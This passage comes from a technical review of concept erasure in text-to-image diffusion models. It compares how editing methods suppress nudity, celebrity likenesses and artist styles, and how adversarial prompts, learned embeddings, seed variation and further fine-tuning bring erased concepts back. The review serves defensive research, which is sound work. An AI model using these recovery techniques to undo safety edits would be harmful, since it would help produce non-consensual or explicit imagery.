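| ESD | 0.103 | 0.408 | 0.062 | 14.29 | 0.152 | 0.124 | 0.249 | 15.73 |
| Receler | 0.033 | 0.287 | 0.025 | 14.59 | 0.149 | 0.327 | 0.207 | 15.88 |
| MACE | 0.189 | 0.454 | 0.134 | 13.09 | 0.060 | 0.133 | 0.096 | 22.15 |
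| SAFREE | 0.172 | 0.438 | 0.126 | 25.75 | 0.057 | 0.491 | 0.192 | 22.24 |
| AdaVD | 0.347 | 0.637 | 0.523 | 14.36 | 0.382 | 0.593 | 0.701 | 14.34 |
| UCE | 0.372 | 0.140 | 0.327 | 13.54 | 0.196 | 0.571 | 0.427 | 13.95 |
| CURE | 0.427 | 0.587 | 0.382 | 14.05 | 0.263 | 0.574 | 0.592 | 13.78 |
| CASE | 0.207 | 0.601 | 0.174 | 13.56 | 0.016 | 0.402 | 0.027 | 14.32 |

SAFREE, which mainly edits the embeddings, suppresses styles fairly well and resists the attack, but its FID of 25.75 is far worse than the unedited model's 13.20. By contrast, AdaVD's retention of 0.637 equals the unedited model's, but the attack succeeds against it 52% of the time, almost as often as with no edit. The high retention fits Wang and colleagues' own results for AdaVD. After they erased Snoopy, their pictures of Mickey Mouse had an FID of 5.7 against the originals, compared with 33 for the next-best method.

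This weakness is clearer for celebrities. AdaVD removed them from every image generated from an ordinary prompt, but 42% of the attacks worked, compared with 45% on the unedited model. This may be because AdaVD weakens its projection for tokens that don't resemble the concept's name, and a Ring-A-Bell prompt can suggest a person through unrelated tokens. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. So an edit inside the denoiser isn't necessarily robust, particularly if what it removes depends on how closely the prompt's tokens match the concept's name, as in AdaVD.

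In SAFREE's ablation, most of the suppression came from editing the input embeddings. Yoon and colleagues tested the method on P4D, a set of adversarial prompts for nudity that succeed 99% of the time on the unedited model. Projecting the embeddings, with the limit on denoising steps, lowered the rate to 46%. Adding the component that weakens features inside the denoiser lowered it to 38%.

UCE's measured retention depends on which neighbouring concepts are tested. In the original benchmark study, removing a style with UCE left nearby dictionary words almost unaffected (0.696, against 0.698 without the edit). In the table, retention of other artists drops from 0.636 to 0.140. These figures fit the prediction from the geometry of projection that damage will concentrate on the most similar concepts, although the two studies may also have run UCE with different settings.

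Moon and colleagues combine the four measures in a harmonic mean, and CASE scores highest in every category. For nudity, it scores only slightly higher than UCE, at 0.608 against 0.593. CASE nearly eliminates successful attacks there but preserves much less than UCE does. CASE also has an advantage in the retention test for styles, characters and celebrities, because the test measures retention on the same nine concepts that CASE protects. This doesn't affect the comparison between text and activation directions, because both versions had the same protection.

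CASE also did well against other attacks meant to elicit nudity. UnlearnDiffAtk, which searches for adversarial words, succeeded 35% of the time against CASE and at least 83% of the time against every other method in the table. Attacks that used a learned embedding succeeded about equally often against SAFREE (22.5%) and CASE (23.2%). CASE became less precise as it erased more concepts. Without a retain list, the CLIP score for styles it was supposed to keep fell from 25.1 with one erased style to 19.6 with 100.

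### The same training on the text encoder and the U-Net

AdvUnlearn dates from 2024 and used Stable Diffusion 1.4, but it compares the text encoder with the denoiser more directly. *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the method, kept the training objective the same and varied which weights it trained, much as ESD-x and ESD-u do within the U-Net.

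Each of the 1,000 training rounds has two parts. First, an attack looks for a modified prompt $c'$ that makes the edited model behave like the original one on the concept $c$:

$$c^{\text{adv}}=\arg\min_{c'}\;\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c')-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,c)\rVert^2$$

The attack does this by tuning a vector at the front of the prompt for 30 steps. The training then applies ESD's objective to the successful prompt and adds a penalty for changing the model's predictions on ordinary prompts $\tilde{c}$:

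$$\ell(\theta)=\ell_{\text{ESD}}(\theta,c^{\text{adv}})+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde{c}}\,\lVert\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\tilde{c})-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,\tilde{c})\rVert^2$$

The ordinary prompts come from a list of 243 prompts, such as "a photo of" followed by an everyday object. The table shows results for nudity, with UnlearnDiffAtk as the test attack.

| Part trained | Training | Attack success rate | FID |
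|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% | 16.7 |
| U-Net | ESD | 73.2% | 18.2 |
| U-Net | ESD on adversarial prompts, no penalty | 43.5% | 26.5 |
| U-Net | AdvUnlearn | 64.8% | 19.9 |
| Text encoder | ESD | 3.5% | 59.1 |
| Text encoder | AdvUnlearn | 21.1% | 19.3 |

With the full method, training the text encoder gave a much lower attack success rate than training the U-Net, at about the same FID. Plain ESD on the text encoder lowered the attack success rate further but ruined ordinary images. The penalty on ordinary prompts matters more when training the text encoder, because every prompt passes through it and a careless change affects every image.

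Although the FIDs are equal, images generated with the AdvUnlearn encoder matched their prompts less closely. Their CLIP score was 29.0, compared with 31.1 for the unedited model and 30.2 for ESD on the U-Net. The encoder and the U-Net also differ in size, and the table gives only one strength setting for each, so a different penalty weight might have suited the U-Net better.

Success rates also depend on the type of attack. UnlearnDiffAtk uses only words, which reach the denoiser only through the edited encoder. CCE instead learns a new token embedding from pictures of the concept and inserts it into the prompt. Against the AdvUnlearn encoder, switching from UnlearnDiffAtk to CCE raised the success rate from 21.1% to 39.4% for nudity, from 2% to 28% for Van Gogh, and from 6% to 36% for churches. The learned token still passes through the edited encoder, so this test is milder than restoring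 the original encoder.

Zhang and colleagues also tested how well their encoder carries over to related models. The attack success rate fell from 96% to 16% in Stable Diffusion 1.5, but only from 90% to 61% in DreamShaper, a less similar model. Training is slow, at 79 seconds per round and about 22 hours in total on one graphics card.

#### Editing one block and transferring it to Flux

For styles and objects, Zhang and colleagues found it enough to train the first layer of the text encoder, while nudity needed more layers. Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, found a way to erase nudity too by changing only the first block. Their method, HiRM, adjusts the weights of that block but measures the error at the output of the last one:

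$$\min_{\theta_1}\;\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert h_t^{(L)}-k\,\hat{r}_t\rVert^2$$

Here $\theta_1$ are the first block's weights, $h_t^{(L)}$ is the last block's output for token $t$ of a prompt about the concept, $\hat{r}_t$ is a random direction and $k$ sets its length. A second version, HiRM-S, replaces the random directions with the embedding of a broader concept, such as "painting" for Van Gogh.

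Lee and colleagues first tried pushing the first block's output in random directions. Nudity fell from 24.8% of images to 0.75% on a set of risky prompts, but the CLIP score on everyday captions fell from 31.0 to 18.7. The researchers suggest that early layers hold partial features that many concepts share, and that complete meanings form only later. When they measured the error at the last block instead, the CLIP score stayed at 30.4, against 31.5 for the unedited model on a larger set of captions. Where a method measures a concept can therefore matter as much as where it changes the weights. CASE's results support this, since it edits the matrices that feed cross-attention but takes its directions from the output.

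Lee and colleagues also put the HiRM encoder into FLUX.1-dev, where CLIP supplies only the pooled vector, and left the T5 encoder unchanged. The table shows the share of images with nudity for the shortest set of Ring-A-Bell prompts and the ordinary I2P prompts.

| FLUX.1-dev | Ring-A-Bell | I2P | Ring-A-Bell, with HiRM added | I2P, with HiRM added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No denoiser edit | 88.4% | 4.5% | 37.9% | 3.2% |
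| ESD | 41.1% | 2.9% | 12.6% | 2.5% |
| Concept Ablation | 11.6% | 1.8% | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| EraseAnything | 29.5% | 2.6% | 3.2% | 1.6% |

On its own, the new encoder more than halved the success of the attack but lowered the I2P figure by less than a third. This is likely because Ring-A-Bell tunes its prompts on CLIP. Such prompts may have little effect through T5 and work largely through the pooled vector, which HiRM has changed. With ordinary prompts, T5 also encodes the subject, and that encoding still reaches the denoiser.

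Concept Ablation uses fine-tuning to redirect a concept to a harmless anchor, and EraseAnything is a fine-tuning method designed for Flux. Combining HiRM with these denoiser edits worked better than any of them alone. If the two edits failed independently, the attack would succeed about 18% of the time against ESD with HiRM and 13% against EraseAnything with HiRM. The observed rates were lower, but each set seems to contain only 95 prompts, so a rate of 3.2% means three images.

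Combining encoder and U-Net edits can have side effects. In Stable Diffusion, Lee and colleagues paired a HiRM-S encoder that erases nudity with a U-Net that another method had edited to remove 50 celebrities. The celebrities stayed erased, but accuracy on people the model was supposed to keep fell from 88% to 79%.

### Two routes into FLUX.1

SHIFT tests steering through the pooled CLIP embedding and through the text tokens in the same model. Konovalova and colleagues use the difference-of-means method, with 20 pairs of prompts for an object and 135 for nudity. They get one steering vector for the pooled embedding and one for each text token after each of the 19 double-stream blocks. They compute these vectors at the first denoising step and reuse them at all the others.

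SHIFT steers the output of a block because the block adds an update to its input. $X^{-}$ and $R^{-}$ are the text tokens and the update without the concept, and $X^{+}$ and $R^{+}$ are the same quantities with it. Changing only the update turns the output $X^{-}+R^{-}$ into $X^{-}+R^{+}$, which still differs from the desired $X^{+}+R^{+}$ by $X^{+}-X^{-}$. Shifting the whole output removes this difference. Erasure applies the same shift in reverse. The argument is exact for one pair of prompts and one block, but SHIFT steers all the blocks, so earlier steering has already changed the input to each later block.

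The experiments favour steering the block output over the attention output. Steering the block output reduced the CLIP score for Snoopy from 28.0 to 18.7, and steering the attention output reduced it to 18.6. But steering the block output changed other concepts less, with an FID of 37 instead of 56 for dogs and 40 instead of 74 for Pikachu.

On FLUX.1 [schnell], nudity was detected 105 times with SHIFT, compared with 342 for Concept Ablation, the best fine-tuning baseline, and 364 for UCE. The gap between SHIFT and UCE is much smaller on FLUX.1 [dev], a guidance-distilled version that takes more steps, with 152 detections for SHIFT and 173 for UCE. Several baselines have no recommended settings for Flux, so better tuning might narrow the gap on FLUX.1 [schnell] too.

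The next table shows what happens as the steering inside the transformer becomes stronger. FID compares pictures of dogs with the unedited model's.

| Strength in the transformer | CLIP score, Snoopy | CLIP score, dog | FID, dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 28.01 | 24.62 | – |
| 0 | 26.51 | 24.61 | 15.7 |
| 10 | 23.44 | 24.70 | 28.7 |
| 15 | 21.51 | 24.70 | 33.5 |
| 20 | 18.74 | 24.63 | 37.2 |
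| 25 | 16.70 | 24.44 | 41.1 |

The row at strength zero, the test mentioned earlier, seems to leave only the pooled edit. A caption in the paper's appendix supports that reading, since it describes the first setting in the series as "only text steering". The pooled edit alone accounts for 1.5 points of the 9.3-point fall at strength 20. There is no row with transformer steering alone, so we can't tell how much the pooled edit adds once the tokens are also steered.

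This experiment did not include edits to the T5 embeddings before the first block, so the weakness of the pooled edit doesn't show that all input-side edits to FLUX.1 are weak. The blocks nearest the input had the most effect when steered. Steering only blocks 0 to 6 lowered the Snoopy score to 21.7, while steering only blocks 12 to 18 lowered it to 26.2, about the same as the pooled edit alone. Early denoising steps also had more effect than later ones. Steering only the first two of the four steps achieved almost the full reduction (18.8), while steering only the last two achieved almost none beyond the pooled edit (26.5).

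SHIFT also worked on prompts that avoid the concept's name. For "Charlie Brown's dog", the similarity to Snoopy fell from 24.6 to 17.0. Only 72 of the 4,703 I2P prompts mention nudity in any form, and on the rest SHIFT reduced nudity detections on FLUX.1 [dev] from an estimated 544 to 146. Konovalova and colleagues did not test prompts that an attacker had tuned against SHIFT, so these results don't show how it would perform where AdaVD failed.

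### Where the results conflict

AdvUnlearn favours the text encoder, while CASE finds that edits based on text directions are weak, and SHIFT finds the same for edits to the pooled vector. These findings conflict less than they seem to because the edits are so different. CASE's text version is a fixed linear change built from six short phrases, and SHIFT's pooled edit leaves the T5 tokens alone. AdvUnlearn retrains a whole nonlinear network on adversarial prompts, so it covers many more ways of requesting the concept.

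If the range of wordings is what matters, text directions should improve when they come from more varied prompts, and for Pikachu they did. Replacing the six templates with natural prompts improved suppression, and adding more prompts improved it further but degraded other characters. Activation directions needed only a few natural prompts. Taking directions from activations may therefore be a quick way to get the coverage that AdvUnlearn gets from 22 hours of training.

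None of these studies compares CASE with AdvUnlearn, and attack rates from separate papers can't be used to compare them. When UnlearnDiffAtk targets nudity, UCE's attack rate is 35% according to Lee and colleagues, 43% according to Yoon and colleagues and 99% in the CASE experiments. For SAFREE the figures are 41%, 28% and 83%. One possible reason is that some tests reuse a fixed list of adversarial prompts, while others tune new prompts against each edited model, which is a much harder test.

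Papers also differ in how they rank the baselines. On FLUX.1-dev with the I2P prompts, Lee and colleagues found less nudity with Concept Ablation (1.8% of images) than with UCE (3.3%), while Konovalova and colleagues report more detections for Concept Ablation (344) than for UCE (173). Lee and colleagues counted images rather than body parts, and the detector thresholds differed too, but such a large reversal suggests that the baselines' settings also matter.

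SAFREE's effect on image quality also varies between comparisons. Its FID of 22 for nudity is the worst in the CASE table, while its FID of 6.8 is among the best in Lee and colleagues' table. The first figure compares its images with photographs, and the second compares them with the unedited model's output. The two results are compatible despite the very different rankings. The square root of FID satisfies the triangle inequality, and the unedited model itself scores 13.2 against photographs, so images with an FID of 6.8 from the unedited model's output could score up to about 39 against photographs. *eval-unlearn* (2026) addresses some of these problems by running fine-tuning, closed-form and run-time methods on a common base model, with nine standard measures and a public leaderboard that records every setting.

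## Recovery tests: whether an erased concept can be brought back

### Who can undo an edit

The attack rates so far come mostly from attacks that use prompts. Users of a hosted service can change only their prompts, because the company runs the text encoder, the denoiser and any filters on its own computers. People who download the weights can change any part of the system. *Concept Acupuncturist* (Xiahou, Qin and colleagues, 2026) treats the two situations separately. It requires an edit to withstand hostile prompts in both cases and, in a released model, to also withstand people who delete whatever code the developer added.

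Anyone who runs the model themselves can leave out a run-time edit, whether it acts on the embeddings, like SAFREE, or on the activations, like SAEUron. Run-time edits also slow down every request. On SDXL-Turbo, a distilled version of SDXL that needs only one to four steps, SAFREE added 14% to the generation time and SAEUron added 73%. An edit stored in the weights adds no generation time and can't be left out in this way, but it protects only if the developer keeps the original weights private. The original weights of Stable Diffusion 1.4, the model that most of these studies edit, have been public since 2022.

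Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) describes the company's safeguards for FLUX.2. The company filters nudity and pornography out of the training data, fine-tunes the model in several rounds to suppress certain concepts, and screens content on its hosted service. It also supplies filters with the open weights. However, it acknowledges that people can modify the weights or run them without safeguards, and that it can't recall every copy. Filtering the data should leave less to recover, although a model can still combine harmless things it learned into a harmful picture.

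An outside firm, Cinder, tested FLUX.2 and rival models with nearly 4,000 prompts for sexual images of real people or children. Fine-tuning had reduced vulnerabilities by 77% to 98% compared with earlier versions of the same models. The tests did not measure whether further training could undo this reduction. Black Forest Labs expects undoing it to be harder than with other models.

### Avoiding a concept or destroying it

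If an edited model draws an ordinary landscape when someone asks for a Van Gogh, it may have lost the style, or it may only have stopped connecting the style with the name. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) calls the first possibility destruction and the second avoidance. Destruction makes images of the concept improbable whatever the input. Avoidance redirects the guidance that comes from the prompt, so the model can still draw the concept if something else leads it there.

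The tests used seven methods to erase ten objects, such as churches and golf balls, and the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The methods were UCE, RECE, ESD-x, ESD-u, gradient ascent, task vectors and STEREO.

Gradient ascent is ordinary training in reverse. It takes images of the concept and changes the weights so that the denoising error goes up:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\rho\,\nabla_\theta\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)\rVert^2$$

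Here $\rho$ is the step size. The error can grow without limit, and long runs ruin the whole model, so Lu and colleagues stopped after 60 steps, or after 10 for two of the concepts.

The task-vector method trains a copy of the model to produce more of the concept, which gives weights $\theta^{+}$. It then moves the original weights $\theta^*$ the opposite way:

$$\theta=\theta^*-\alpha\,(\theta^{+}-\theta^*)$$

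This applies the steering-vector idea to weights instead of activations. Lu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1.75. STEREO alternates between searching for prompts that still produce the concept and erasing it again. It then fine-tunes the model in a second stage meant to preserve other concepts.

The table shows the percentage of images in which a classifier recognised the erased concept. The learned input is an embedding tuned to bring the concept back, and the adversarial words come from UnlearnDiffAtk. For the half-finished images, the unedited model ran the first 5 or 10 of 50 steps and the edited model ran the rest. The last row gives accuracy on the twelve concepts that were not erased.

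| | UCE | RECE | ESD-x | ESD-u | Task vector | Gradient ascent | STEREO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 4.4 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Learned input | 71.2 | 58.2 | 65.9 | 31.8 | 6.2 | 0.6 | 6.3 |
| Adversarial words | 26.8 | 7.2 | 21.0 | 16.6 | 10.3 | 6.5 | 3.7 |
| Half-finished image, 5 steps | 42.7 | 36.5 | 37.8 | 32.5 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 3.2 |
| Half-finished image, 10 steps | 62.1 | 45.4 | 54.8 | 36.9 | 6.1 | 3.2 | 21.2 |
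| Added noise | 21.9 | 13.0 | 30.7 | 27.7 | 11.0 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| Masked image | 69.1 | 68.2 | 69.1 | 68.5 | 66.8 | 61.7 | 63.8 |
| Other concepts | 75.0 | 71.7 | 71.3 | 70.4 | 60.4 | 52.2 | 52.8 |

All seven methods look successful with ordinary prompts, which produced the concept in less than 5% of images. The learned input produced it in 0.6% to 71.2% of images, depending on the method.

The most informative comparison is between ESD-x, which trains the cross-attention layers that read the prompt, and ESD-u, which trains the other layers but is otherwise the same. The learned input recovered the concept in 65.9% of images after ESD-x and in 31.8% after ESD-u. Accuracy on other concepts was almost the same, at 71.3% and 70.4%. The difference in recovery is roughly ten times the reported standard deviations, while the difference in accuracy is within them. Editing the other layers instead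 of cross-attention therefore halved recovery with almost no measured loss of accuracy on other concepts.

ESD-u's advantage was largest when someone tried to recover the concept through the prompt. It was smaller when the edited model took over after five steps, where the two rates were 37.8% and 32.5%, and with added noise, where they were 30.7% and 27.7%.

RECE's repeated edits hide the concept better than UCE's single edit, but some embeddings can still restore it, as expected from the algebra of closed-form edits. Repeating the edit lowered the success rate of adversarial words from 26.8% to 7.2%, but lowered that of the learned input, which doesn't have to correspond to a real word, only from 71.2% to 58.2%.

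Gradient ascent and STEREO resist nearly every test, but their models draw only about 52% of the other concepts recognisably. Task vectors fall in between, with 60% of the other concepts still recognisable. None of these seven methods keeps both recovery through the learned input below 30% and accuracy on other concepts above 61%.

The masked-image row is not very informative because the model filled a hole covering only 19% of a picture of the concept, while the classifier judged the whole picture. The unedited model scored just 77.7%. CLIP scores for the filled area alone differ more between methods, from 26.9 for UCE to 22.7 for STEREO, compared with 29.5 for the unedited model.

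The added-noise figures also need a caveat because they come from the best of 24 images for each prompt, as chosen by CLIP. But an erased concept can return without strong noise. A standard sampler that adds moderate noise at each step produced it in 13% of images after ESD-u, 17% after UCE and 20% after ESD-x.

#### Two kinds of erasure or a scale?

Some evidence suggests two mechanisms. UCE, ESD-x and ESD-u leave traces of the concept in several unrelated tests, whereas gradient ascent leaves few except in the test with masked images. Lu and colleagues also tracked how each model's images changed as the erasure was strengthened. With gradient ascent and task vectors, the images moved steadily away from the concept and often settled on one replacement. With ESD, they became more varied and closer to what the model generates without a prompt, as one would expect if the edit had disabled the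 guidance.

Other results don't fit the dichotomy between avoidance and destruction, which Lu and colleagues write "is not absolute". STEREO looks destructive when the attack comes through text, but it completed half-finished images of the concept 21.2% of the time after ten steps, compared with 3.2% for gradient ascent. The task-vector model resisted the learned input but still filled in a recognisable *Starry Night*. ESD-u, supposedly an avoidance method, had a lower CLIP score in the masked area than gradient ascent (23.9 against 24.8), although the difference is well within the spread of the data.

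The comparison also did not match the methods for edit strength. A stronger ESD-u edit might have behaved like gradient ascent, including the damage to other concepts. Part of gradient ascent's resistance may also be a general loss of ability, since a model that draws other things badly will redraw the erased concept badly too. This loss can't be the main reason, because accuracy on other concepts fell by about a third relative to UCE, while recovery through the learned input fell from 71.2% to 0.6%.

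A successful recovery may also come from the learned input rather than the edited model, because the input contains information taken from pictures of the concept. The comparison lacks a control model that had never seen the concept, which would show how much the input contributes by itself. Lu and colleagues sketch a proof that adding noise gives an edited model a nonzero chance of drawing the concept. The proof doesn't show how large that chance is, and it assumes that traces of the concept remain, which is the point in question.

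The distinction therefore usefully describes two extremes, but the experiments suggest it without firmly establishing it. The measured rates look more like a scale, and a method's position on it changes with the test.

### Concepts that return by chance

A different sample of starting noise can bring an erased concept back without an attack, but researchers often test a prompt with only one fixed sample. In *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) took 200 prompts for nudity and generated one image from each with a fixed starting noise, then 20 more with different samples, without changing the prompt or the model. The table gives the share of images that a classifier flagged. The last column covers only prompts that had passed the fixed test.

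| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | One fixed noise | 20 random noises | Random noises, prompts that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 84.5% | 85.2% | 70% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 76.0% | 81.1% | 55% |
| SAFREE | 41.0% | 35.9% | 31% |
| UCE | 35.5% | 33.5% | 25% |
| MACE | 30.5% | 30.9% | 22% |
| Receler | 19.5% | 17.3% | 12% |
| ESD | 14.0% | 12.8% | 7% |
| SalUn | 2.0% | 2.2% | 1% |

Komaei Koma and colleagues stress that nudity came back in up to 55% of images, but that figure is for Forget-Me-Not, a fine-tuning method that had barely suppressed nudity to begin with. The first two columns are similar for every method, so a test with one noise sample per prompt gives a fair estimate of the average failure rate, but it can't show that a particular prompt is safe. When retested with ESD, prompts that had passed failed 7% of the time, and the totals imply that prompts that had failed did so again about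 half the time.

Even a 7% rate matters on a service where people can generate images repeatedly. If every prompt carried that risk, 77% of people who generated 20 images would see nudity at least once. The real share is probably lower, because the risk is likely concentrated in some prompts.

The cause, according to Komaei Koma and colleagues, is that fine-tuning spends most of its limited steps on noise samples that no longer produce the concept. Their remedy generates an image from each of $N$ starting noises and has a classifier rate its confidence $A_i$ that the concept is there. It then weights the erasure loss for each sample by

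$$w_i=\frac{A_i}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_j A_j+\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If four samples have confidences of 0.9, 0.1, 0 and 0, their weights are about 3.6, 0.4, 0 and 0, so nearly all the training goes to the sample that still fails. In practice they draw 20 samples and train on the four with the highest weights.

Reweighting the samples during training reduced ESD's failures over the 4,000 images from 510 to 201 and Receler's from 693 to 326, and slightly improved image quality, measured by FID, in both cases. UCE, MACE and SAFREE cannot use this method because they have no training loop. SalUn, which fine-tunes only the weights that matter most for the concept, did well without it, but its FID was worse, at 23.0 against 17.8 for the unedited model.

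### Sparse features and pruned neurons

SAEUron erases precisely chosen features, but only while its code is running. Xiahou and colleagues designed ConceptACP to make equally precise edits to the model's weights. It uses sparse autoencoders to find the cross-attention block and the features most closely tied to a concept. It then multiplies those features by negative numbers, records the block's resulting output, and fine-tunes only that block to produce the same output without the autoencoder.

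On SDXL-Turbo, they compared it with SAEUron, ESD, UCE and ConceptPrune, which zeroes the neurons that respond most to the concept. In the table, "forgotten" is the share of images from ordinary prompts in which a classifier no longer found nudity. The other columns show how often nudity appeared with the I2P prompts and with two sets of adversarial prompts.

| Nudity, four steps | Forgotten | I2P | MMA | UnlearnDiffAtk |
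|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 11.6% | 13.3% | 42.0% | 36.6% |
| ESD | 25.1% | 12.9% | 38.2% | 30.8% |
| UCE | 30.6% | 9.5% | 36.7% | 30.4% |
| SAEUron | 24.8% | 4.6% | 11.5% | 18.1% |
| ConceptPrune | 71.2% | 0.8% | 6.3% | 1.4% |
| ConceptACP | 97.6% | 3.3% | 16.6% | 6.0% |

Pruning and both feature-based edits resisted the attacks better than ESD and UCE, but this is weak evidence about robustness because ESD and UCE had hardly erased nudity even before the attacks. Xiahou and colleagues suspect that four denoising steps are too few for ESD, which was designed for models with dozens. The attacks were also weak. UnlearnDiffAtk's prompts succeeded only 36.6% of the time on the unedited model, compared with 100% in the AdvUnlearn experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and Xiahou and colleagues note that such prompts transfer poorly between models.

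The ranking also changes with the concept. UnlearnDiffAtk recovered Van Gogh's style about 8% of the time with both ConceptACP and UCE. It recovered churches less often with ConceptACP (16%) than with UCE (27%), but parachutes much more often (22% against 6%). SAEUron's rate for parachutes was 34%, higher than the unedited model's 29%. Xiahou and colleagues find that churches and parachutes are spread over more features than nudity is, which makes them harder to isolate.

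### Defences that go beyond the prompt

#### Training on pictures

An attack can recover an erased concept without using any text. *VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.4, including one that uses no text. The table compares that attack's success rate with the highest rate among the other six, which work through prompts or embeddings.

| | Van Gogh: text | Van Gogh: no text | Taylor Swift: text | Taylor Swift: no text | Nudity: text | Nudity: no text |
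|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 96% | 76% | 100% | 100% | 70.5% | 42.4% |
| ESD | 32% | 60% | 98% | 96% | 46.5% | 39.0% |
| RECE | 64% | 72% | – | – | 21.8% | 41.5% |
| AdvUnlearn | 44% | 68% | – | – | 49.3% | 44.9% |
| STEREO | 4% | 46% | 0% | 94% | 1.1% | 47.5% |
| VisualErase | 0% | 0% | 8% | 6% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

STEREO blocked every text attack on Taylor Swift's likeness, but the test without text recovered it 94% of the time. This agrees with Lu and colleagues' finding that STEREO is weaker against half-finished pictures than against text. For nudity, all the older methods in the table score about the same as the unedited model in the test without text.

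The VisualErase method trains on pairs of pictures. One shows the concept and the other is an edited copy without it, for example the same scene in a realistic style instead of Van Gogh's. Let $z$ be the compressed grid of the first picture and $z^{\text{ref}}$ that of the copy. Training mixes noise into the first, $z_t=\alpha_tz+\sigma_t\epsilon$, where $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ set the proportions of picture and noise. The model should predict whatever noise would make the copy the right answer, which means

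$$\epsilon^{\text{redir}}=\frac{z_t-\alpha_tz^{\text{ref}}}{\sigma_t}=\epsilon+\frac{\alpha_t}{\sigma_t}\,(z-z^{\text{ref}}).$$

In the right-hand form, the target is the real noise plus the difference between the two pictures, so the model learns to remove Van Gogh's brushwork as if it were noise. Xiang and colleagues train the model both with the picture's caption and with an empty prompt, and penalize changes to its predictions on the edited copies.

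Using the empty prompt in training made the most difference. When training used only the caption, the test without text still recovered the erased concept 66% of the time, even though training changed all the attention layers. The rate was 2% when training used only the empty prompt. An internal edit can therefore remain tied to the prompt if its training always includes text.

Xiang and colleagues then kept the full objective and varied which weights they trained, again for Van Gogh. With 50 test cases, 2% is one image.

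| Weights trained | UnlearnDiffAtk | No text | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys and values of cross-attention | 2% | 46% | 21.1 |
| All of cross-attention | 0% | 2% | 17.4 |
| Self-attention | 6% | 0% | 14.2 |
| All attention layers | 0% | 0% | 14.7 |
| Everything outside cross-attention | 2% | 0% | 14.5 |

This is the clearest evidence so far that where an edit is made affects recovery. Changing only the keys and values, as UCE does, stopped the adversarial words but left the concept recoverable without text in 46% of cases and gave the worst image quality. Also editing the queries and output matrices, which handle image features, reduced that rate to 2%.

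The experiment covered one style and did not test whether the model could still imitate other artists' styles. Xiang and colleagues inspected the eight images that produced the nonzero text-attack rates for Taylor Swift and found that none looked like her, so these appear to be detector errors.

#### Choosing what to erase

*AEGIS* (2026) also edits the U-Net, but its improvement comes from a better description of the concept. Li, Li and colleagues compared the noise predictions for "nudity" with those for related words, and found that those for "naked" were close while those for "sexual" and "erotic" were further away. After ESD had erased "nudity", the predictions for "nudity" and "naked" had shifted a good deal, but those for "sexual" and "erotic" had hardly changed, so an attack can use the parts of the concept that the chosen word doesn't cover.

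AEGIS replaces the word in ESD's target with a learned embedding, and keeps adjusting that embedding during training so that it stays near the centre of the concept.

To protect other concepts, AEGIS limits how far the weights move from their original values. Let $g_e$ be the gradient of the erasure loss and $g_r=\theta-\theta^*$ the distance moved so far. If the next step would take the weights further away, AEGIS changes the gradient to

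$$\hat g=g_e-\omega\,\frac{\langle g_e,g_r\rangle}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\,g_r,$$

with $\omega$ rising from 0 towards 1 during training. At $\omega=1$ this is the same projection that activation edits use to delete a direction. It removes the part of the step that leads directly away from the original model, and leaves the part that moves sideways.

After nudity was erased from Stable Diffusion 1.4, the UnlearnDiffAtk attack succeeded 8.5% of the time against AEGIS, 14.1% against STEREO and 73.2% against ESD. AEGIS had an FID of 17.4 (lower is better), close to the unedited model's 16.7 and better than STEREO's 18.3. Without AEGIS's learned target, the attack succeeded 52.1% of the time, so the target accounts for most of the gain in robustness.

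Attacks on AdvUnlearn succeeded 21.1% of the time when it trained the text encoder and 64.8% when it trained the U-Net. Li and colleagues measured the same 64.8% for AdvUnlearn on the U-Net, so the two tests seem comparable, and AEGIS brought the U-Net down to 8.5%. The U-Net's poor result with AdvUnlearn therefore apparently came more from the training target than from the choice of component to train. AEGIS's gain was smaller on Stable Diffusion 2.1, which has a different text encoder. Attacks on that version succeeded 26.8% of the time for nudity and 28% for Van Gogh, compared with 12% for Van Gogh on version 1.4.

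The two defence papers report very different rates for the same attack. Li and colleagues found that P4D's adversarial prompts recovered nudity from STEREO's model 46% of the time, while Xiang and colleagues found that they never did. On the unedited model, they reported rates of 100% and 41%, respectively. Xiang and colleagues had replaced NudeNet with a stricter judge because NudeNet often flagged censored or inexplicit images. This change probably explains some of the gap.

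### Further training

None of the attacks on VisualErase or AEGIS involved training the edited model further. Anyone with the weights can do that, and many people do for harmless reasons, such as teaching a model their own drawing style. *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) reports that erased concepts can return after such training.

*Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Aladawi, Alam and Karray, 2026) fine-tuned edited versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 on up to 500 images of things other than the erased concept. It counted a concept as revived once a classifier found it in at least 30% of the generated images and the CLIP score was nearly back to its original level. ESD-x resisted revival better than ESD-u, the reverse of the result with the learned input. Van Gogh's style returned after ESD-u but not after ESD-x. Golf balls returned after fine-tuning on 50 to 100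 images with ESD-u and 200 to 250 with ESD-x.

Aladawi and colleagues suggest that ordinary fine-tuning changes the same weights that ESD-u edited, and so tends to reverse those edits. This is tentative because only two concepts were tested, but it means that neither version of ESD is more robust overall. ESD-u holds up better against unusual inputs, while ESD-x holds up better against later training. Receler kept both concepts below the threshold.

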